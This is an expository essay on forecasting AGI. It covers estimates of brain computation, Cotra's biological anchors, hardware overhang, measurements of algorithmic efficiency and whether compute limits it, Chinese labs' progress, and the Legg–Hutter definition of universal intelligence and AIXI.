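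Physics suggests a limit on how fast the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg's version, which assumes less energy per bit, gives about 2 × 10²². If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. The last two rows of the table are above this limit, so they describe the computing power a digital computer would need to imitate chemistry, not the brain's own computation.

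Carlsmith also cites an estimate that real cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶, close to the range he got by counting spikes. This check is rough, but it relies on energy measurements rather than a theory of what neurons compute.

A less developed approach compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts (2015), a forecasting project, estimated how often signals cross the brain's connections and converted the result to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion assumes that the ratio of communication to arithmetic is similar in brains and computers, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

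Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in the only existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

Experts disagree partly because some start with a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. There is little evidence either way, so their answers depend heavily on where they start.

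### A brain's worth of chips

One H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain. The Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| If matching a brain takes | One H100 equals | Colossus 2 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 brains | 150 million brains |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 brain | 1.5 million brains |
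| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1/100 of a brain | 15,000 brains |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | a millionth of a brain | 1.5 brains |

Even in the last row, which Carlsmith thought unlikely to be too low, a single existing site does enough arithmetic for one mind.

Chips compare much less favorably with the brain on memory. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a brain's connections fill 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 chips, or 12,500 if there are 10¹⁵ synapses. A chip that matches the brain in arithmetic therefore has less than a thousandth of its memory. If Colossus 2 has memory in the same proportion, it could hold about 1,200 different brains instead of 1.5 million. It could run many more copies of a single mind, though, because copies can share one set of parameters.

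The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly, since each neuron connects to thousands of others. In the large simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed, communication between processors was a major bottleneck. One of these, which Izhikevich ran in 2005, had as many neurons and synapses as a human brain but used only 27 ordinary processors. He didn't have the memory to store the synapses, so the program generated them again each time it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Nobody would expect this system to think, even on a faster machine, because its connections came from a program instead of a lifetime of learning.

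An AI may not need as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would fit on one H100 at one byte per parameter. The memory and FLOP/s figures are a guide to what a brain-like design needs, but they don't give the minimum for intelligence of any kind.

### Running a mind and producing one

The figures so far are for running a finished mind, and producing one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

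For people, the closest equivalent to training is growing up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a simple estimate of the computation involved, taking a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time a person needs to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-6 Astra's training run, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP by the *New York Times* figure, used about a thousand times as much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 slightly higher, at 1.3 × 10²⁷. Across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, Astra's run comes to between 10 and 100,000 lifetimes. At 20% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform the operations of one lifetime in about 55 minutes:

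10²⁴ / (1.5 × 10²¹ × 0.2) = 3,333 seconds

If a person becomes generally intelligent using 10²⁴ operations, it is strange that people can still disagree about whether a system trained with 10²⁷ operations is generally intelligent.

### Explaining the thousandfold gap

People who believe that ideas are missing can read the gap as a measure of how wasteful current methods are. On this reading, the brain is proof that a far more efficient way of learning exists, and more hardware is a poor substitute for finding it.

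AI training seems to waste data more than computation. By the age of ten, a brain has performed about 3 × 10²³ operations and heard perhaps 73 million words, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. Assuming Astra's run used 20 trillion tokens, which is typical of frontier models, it performed about 5 × 10¹³ operations per token. The brain therefore uses some 80 times as much computation per word as Astra's run used per token. The comparison is crude because children do a great deal besides listening, but a method that learns from as few words as a child does might need more computation per word than current models use.

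Another explanation is that the lifetime sum leaves out the evolution that gave people a head start. Cotra points out that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find a learning procedure as good as the one people inherit.

The figure for Astra is probably incomplete too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that such figures usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. They also leave out the brainpower that went into the centuries of human writing that models learn from. A complete account would add to both sides of the comparison, and it is hard to say which would grow more.

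The brain may also do much more computation than Carlsmith thought. It would have to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for one lifetime to equal 10²⁷ operations. That is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating every neuron's spikes, and the bottom of the range that the workshop favoured. If that figure is right, the largest training run has only just matched one lifetime of brain computation, and there is no gap to explain. The low firing rate of neurons counts against it, because most of the operations would update inactive synapses.

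These explanations can all be partly true, and a factor of ten from each would account for the whole gap. But they have different implications. Developers need a discovery if learning methods are wasteful, and more machines if the brain estimate is too low. The explanation from evolution could imply either need, depending on whether researchers can work out a good learning procedure themselves or have to search for it by brute force.

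### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra turned these possibilities into reference points, which she called anchors, and gave each one a probability. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's summary of her report defines a transformative model as one whose copies would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a different standard from AGI.

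| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn roughly as efficiently as people, after an allowance for cruder methods | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network can learn from feedback that takes seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The network has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but feedback takes years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
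| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of every nervous system since the first | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is much higher than 10²⁴ because Cotra thought machines would learn less efficiently than people. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. In her brief comparison of technology with nature, human-made things tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She multiplied 10²⁴ by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford some of the lower totals, and would probably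 have built a transformative model if those had been enough.

The three neural network anchors depend on the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra multiplied the operations the model performs per second of experience, the length of the horizon in seconds, and the number of examples it needs. She assumed a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, the number her median implies, the total is

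10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

A nine-hour horizon multiplies this by about a thousand, and a one-year horizon by about a million. Her medians for longer horizons are somewhat higher because she combined ranges of values rather than single numbers.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon, which is the length of the feedback during training, not the length of the job a finished model can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI progress has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But Cotra allowed for skills learned over short stretches carrying over to longer ones. Some of that carry-over has evidently happened, since models that learned much of what they know by predicting the next token can now finish jobs that take people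 hours. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks explains part of this ability, but the anchors that require less computing power still look more plausible than they did in 2020.

The genome anchor has fared worse. Cotra calculated that, if it were right, training a small model to learn new video games as people do would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed. The anchor also requires each parameter to do millions of operations at a time, whereas ordinary networks do between 1 and 100.

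To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. By this count, Astra's training run equals about 100 seconds of evolution. That much evolution should produce nothing smarter than the first animals with neurons, so human engineers are clearly far more efficient than natural selection at producing some abilities. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, so 10⁴¹ FLOP isn't a strict upper limit.

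The largest training runs are now near the bottom of Cotra's range. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent progress, Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have needed about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor and about a fourteenth of the short-horizon anchor. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered the most likely, is still about 40,000 times larger.

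### Hardware overhang

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Ordinary computers are easily fast enough to simulate so few cells. But Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. This is a small example of a hardware overhang, in which computers are fast enough for a task long before anyone knows how to program them to do it.

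If computers powerful enough for general intelligence exist before anyone knows how to build it (an overhang), the missing discovery would take effect abruptly. Suppose somebody finds a method that learns as efficiently as a person, with training taking 10²⁴ FLOP and the trained system needing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run. At 20% utilisation, Colossus 2 could train the system in 55 minutes and then run 300,000 copies at human speed, provided that the copies shared parameters and that memory was not a constraint.

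Without an overhang, the same discovery would spread much more slowly. If each copy needed 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the whole site could run only one. Even if the hardware available for AGI grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost 14 years to reach 300,000 copies. Society would have time to see what one AGI could do before it had to deal with many.

Deep learning is a partial precedent. According to Epoch AI, training compute grew by a factor of 10 billion between 2010 and 2022. If compute per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year, better chips explain a factor of only about 130. The rest came mostly from developers using more machines, for longer, on a method that had started to work. This growth took twelve years, partly because most of the machines had not been built yet. After a discovery today, many suitable machines would already be running.

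Two things could make the jump more gradual. A robot can't get thirty years of physical experience in an hour, although many robots could learn at once and share the results. A new method would also probably fail many times before it worked, but each failure would take less time than it used to. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could do that many runs in a month, and Epoch AI expected one Microsoft site to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

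Developers may also use up an overhang gradually, because they constantly test new methods and each partial improvement gets more out of their existing hardware. A large jump would require the missing idea to be of little use until it was complete. Nobody has shown that the missing ideas are like this, but researchers working on the worm were stuck for decades despite having enough hardware and a wiring diagram.

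### Narrowing the range

The most direct way to improve the brain estimates is to simulate a small brain at several levels of detail and see which details can be removed without changing its behaviour, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2008. If a simple simulation of spikes behaved like the real animal, including when it learned, the higher estimates in their table would become hard to defend. If the simulation had to include the chemistry inside each cell to match the animal, Carlsmith's central estimate would look too low.

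Better recordings of neurons alone may not show how the brain processes information. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every signal. The methods found structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processed information.

Building an AGI would answer part of the question without any neuroscience. The compute used to train and run the first system that everybody accepted as an AGI would be known, and it would set an upper limit on what general intelligence needs. If a system trained from scratch on about 10²⁴ FLOP, with no more experience than a child gets, could learn new skills as well as an adult, it would show that developers don't have to repeat evolution's computation. It would also show that nearly all of the compute in today's largest training runs is needed only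 because developers don't know a better method.

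## Whether algorithms improve without more hardware

AGI needs less compute as methods improve. If researchers can keep finding better methods on the computers they already have, a halt in hardware growth would only delay AGI. But if finding better methods depends on growing compute, a halt would slow progress in methods too, and the case that hardware is the main obstacle would become much stronger.

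### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by picking a level of performance and tracking how much training compute it takes to reach that level over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, using the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code and noted when in training each one matched AlexNet. They calculated the compute used to reach that point by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through it.

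The best network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer training passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the rule that computing power doubles about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The 44-fold figure depends on details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

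Nobody could retrain hundreds of language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to results for 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token of training data count for more every year:

L = E + A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

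Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which methods make better use of parameters and data. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

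The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, who worked on the estimate, has since called this "clearly false" in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He acknowledged a criticism that the true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Predicting text is also a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They could link easy tests to hard ones because many models had taken several of both. They then assumed that

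C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. On average k was 0.168, and among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly rise with unchanged methods, a developer would have to multiply its compute by

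e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, but the estimate is fourfold from the second Llama generation alone and twentyfold from the third. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

Two other estimates fall on either side of these. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the data and model size fixed, so only the training method could improve.

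| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | nearly 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute to reach the same level across many tests | 6× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a known level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

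Much of the spread is probably due to the estimates defining "algorithm" differently. The lowest figure leaves out better data, while the highest includes everything that happens after prediction training.

### From efficiency to effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), where the factor of 3 is algorithmic efficiency. They supported that factor partly with the AlexNet result, but a 44-fold gain in seven years is only about 1.7-fold a year. The estimate for language models is closer to threefold. Even with their rates for chips and spending unchanged, the choice of algorithmic rate makes a large difference to effective compute after a few years.

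| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6× | 7,800× |
| 3× | 11.25× | 180,000× |
| 6× | 22.5× | 5.8 million× |

Suppose chips stop improving, spending stops rising, and AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the figure invented earlier for illustration. Better methods would have to supply the whole increase, which would take about four years at a sixfold yearly gain, just over six years at threefold, and nearly fifteen at 1.6-fold.

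Even the slowest of these rates would eventually be enough if methods kept improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. But that rate may have depended on the growth in compute.

### Improvements that need scale

A scale-dependent algorithm is a method whose advantage over older methods grows with the compute used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that such methods may account for most of the measured progress in language models. They replaced the parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The newer parts and the switch to the transformer together cut it about eightfold, compared with the nearly 22-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

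That left most of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 unexplained. So Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's lead grew as the models improved. At one level of prediction error the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and at a lower error it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains:

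- Switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352×
- Growing model size and data together, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended: 3.7×
- Everything else: 2.6×
- Total: about 3,400×

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale to use because the gains multiply. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer that never got beyond 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

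Scale dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. Suppose mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, always halves the compute a transformer needs. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold however large the models become, so progress from that starting point is zero. But the same series of models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, because the developers keep training larger ones. An estimate that starts from an old method can therefore show rapid progress in years when nobody invents anything.

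Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude from experiments on models with no more than 29 million parameters. They acknowledged that better tuning might have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data might explain the difference.

Some evidence, however, suggests that algorithms can improve without more hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. It was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of this improvement.

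### How much the measurements exaggerate

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of hardware. He accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress but thinks the error is small in the figures that matter most. He illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers, in an example where mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

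A developer that adopts the method at 10²⁰ FLOP and later scales up to 10²⁵ will credit the method with a fourfold gain. Without the extra compute, the gain would have been only 1.1-fold, so the remaining factor of 3.6 came from hardware.

Davidson answers that AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods, not with methods from many years earlier. In another invented example, a company trains a model using 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model.

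- Gain as the company measures it: 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3
- Gain with compute held at the 2025 level, if the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new ones: (2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

The error shrinks further if the company measures more often. Suppose the advantage of mixture of experts grows by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, and the company's compute grows fourfold a year. Measuring one year after the discovery then overstates the gain by 17%, compared with 4% after three months. The error doesn't build up over later measurements, because both sides of the next comparison use mixture of experts, so its growing advantage cancels out.

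This argument defends the companies' private figures well if the companies measure progress the way Davidson guesses they do. He asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. The argument is a weaker defence of the public estimates, because many of them cover long periods in which compute grew enormously.

A freeze at today's level of compute would also limit algorithmic progress less than a freeze at 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs now use nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so developers could still benefit from any method that works below that scale. They would lose only the improvements that need larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

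### Better data, and the compute behind it

Ho is more cautious than Davidson. His best guess, including training done after a model learns to predict text, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. But he is suspicious of this guess because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, models released almost six years apart, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

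He thinks scale dependence explains part of the gap and better data explains much of the rest. Beren Millidge makes the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, add text generated by other models, and choose material that teaches the skills people care about. Millidge suspects that Meta's old Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Alibaba's much newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that.

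Some of the progress from better data requires no extra hardware. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent methods. But some of the best data comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from a larger model called BERT and kept 97% of its abilities while using 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. When a small model learns from a large one, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from the hardware used to train the large model.

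### Experiments use compute too

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments.

Small tests can overstate or understate how useful an idea will be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it in 2019 on models so small that memory hardly mattered. Developers of much larger models later found it very useful.

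This history comes from Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). His team also tested several improvements on a network about a ninth the size of GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He estimates a larger advantage for the transformer, 10- to 50-fold, but only for developers with enough compute. He concludes that discoveries made without much compute will continue but will matter less.

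A laboratory short of compute might make up for it with more or better researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this works. Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, research output is

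F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the two have equal weight and AI systems suddenly multiply research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Research output rises |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35-fold |
| 0.5 | just under twofold |
| 0 | not at all |

With an elasticity below 1, there is a ceiling that no number of researchers can break through.

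Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, and got two contradictory answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. That implies σ = 2.58, so labour and compute can largely replace each other. But the largest training runs also grew. If researchers need experiments close to that size, each useful experiment became more expensive, and the companies paid for them anyway. On that assumption, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

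There is too little data to tell which of these answers is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments take most of the compute.

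Whether algorithms can improve without more hardware depends largely on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full run. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments approach the size of the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than most outside researchers can get.

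AI systems already do some of this research, which gives a rough indication of whether labour alone is enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in compute or human staff, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Below 15%, progress would continue but gradually slow down if only the AI systems improved.

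They say a shortage of compute for experiments is one thing that could keep the figure down. Economists haven't settled how large that effect is, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer paper that models the same process, leaves it out.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

China offers something close to a natural experiment, because its AI companies have skilled researchers but much less hardware than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If progress depended mainly on hardware, Chinese models should be far behind.

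Chinese laboratories are short of compute but only a little behind American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) credits China's open approach with letting its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite the shortage.

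A rough calculation shows how much companies with less compute than the leaders must gain from better methods or other advantages. If a company has a tenth of the leaders' compute, and the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company would be twelve months behind with equally good methods, so any shorter lag would reflect those gains.

- At seven months behind, it matches leaders who had 10^(7/12), or 3.8, times less effective compute than they have now. It must therefore get 10 / 3.8 = 2.6 times as much from each operation.
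- At four months behind, the same calculation gives 10 / 2.15 = 4.6 times as much.

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 31 million on better chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, so even this case doesn't show that hardware is unimportant.

The biggest confound is that a company can train its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the practice lets a developer match a model trained with several times as much compute. That is about the size of the whole advantage calculated above, so Chinese companies may not have better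 algorithms.

AI laboratories can copy one another's methods. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and once a company has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leader pulls ahead and the others work out what it did.

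Open models may also be further behind closed ones than they appear. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, likewise considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. Still, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, he was surprised that the closed models' lead hadn't grown, given how much more compute their makers have.

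The Chinese record is therefore good evidence that matching an existing model's capabilities takes far less compute than reaching them first. It is weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving if everyone's hardware stopped growing, because Chinese developers would then have fewer new models and methods to learn from. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, where the leading developers have the most compute. Even with others' work to copy, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

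## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Developers find many of their better training methods by trying ideas and keeping those that work, often before anyone can explain why they work. Some researchers expect to reach AGI this way. Others think that someone must first understand what intelligence is.

"Understanding" can mean having a recipe or having a theory. A recipe is a procedure that reliably produces a capable system. A theory explains why the procedure works and predicts what the system will be able to do. Engineers often get the recipe first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water from a mine in 1712, over a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits the efficiency of heat engines. With nuclear reactors the theory came first, and without it probably no one would have found a working arrangement of uranium and graphite by luck.

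The claim that we already know enough to build AGI requires only that we know a method for building it. The steam engine was built before thermodynamics explained it, and if AGI can be built the same way, the lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't undermine the claim. But the claim is doubtful if AGI is like the nuclear reactor, whose designers relied on nuclear physics, because nobody has a theory of intelligence that is as useful.

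### The most complete theory

The best-developed theory starts with a definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, boiled down many psychologists' definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

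- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
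- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that gets the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward everywhere scores 0.5 × (2⁻³ + 2⁻⁵ + 2⁻¹⁰), or about 0.079, which is about 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a trivial program that records which actions have led to reward.

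The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decision-making but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

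AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. AIXI would play it like this:

1. It starts with every computable explanation of the game, giving simpler ones more weight.
2. After each toss, it raises the weight of explanations that predicted the result well and lowers the others.
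3. For each guess it could make, it calculates the expected reward over the whole future, averaging across all the explanations.
4. It makes the best guess, sees the result and repeats.

If the coins kept landing heads, AIXI would soon guess two heads every time. It would also experiment whenever the information seemed likely to be useful later.

### Why the theory isn't a recipe

Nobody can compute the score or run AIXI. Finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to develop a practical test based on the measure. They warned that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would have no reliable way to measure progress. Developers have since made much progress using ordinary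 benchmarks, but they still disagree about whether they have reached AGI.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists usually treat the difference as harmless, though Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice.

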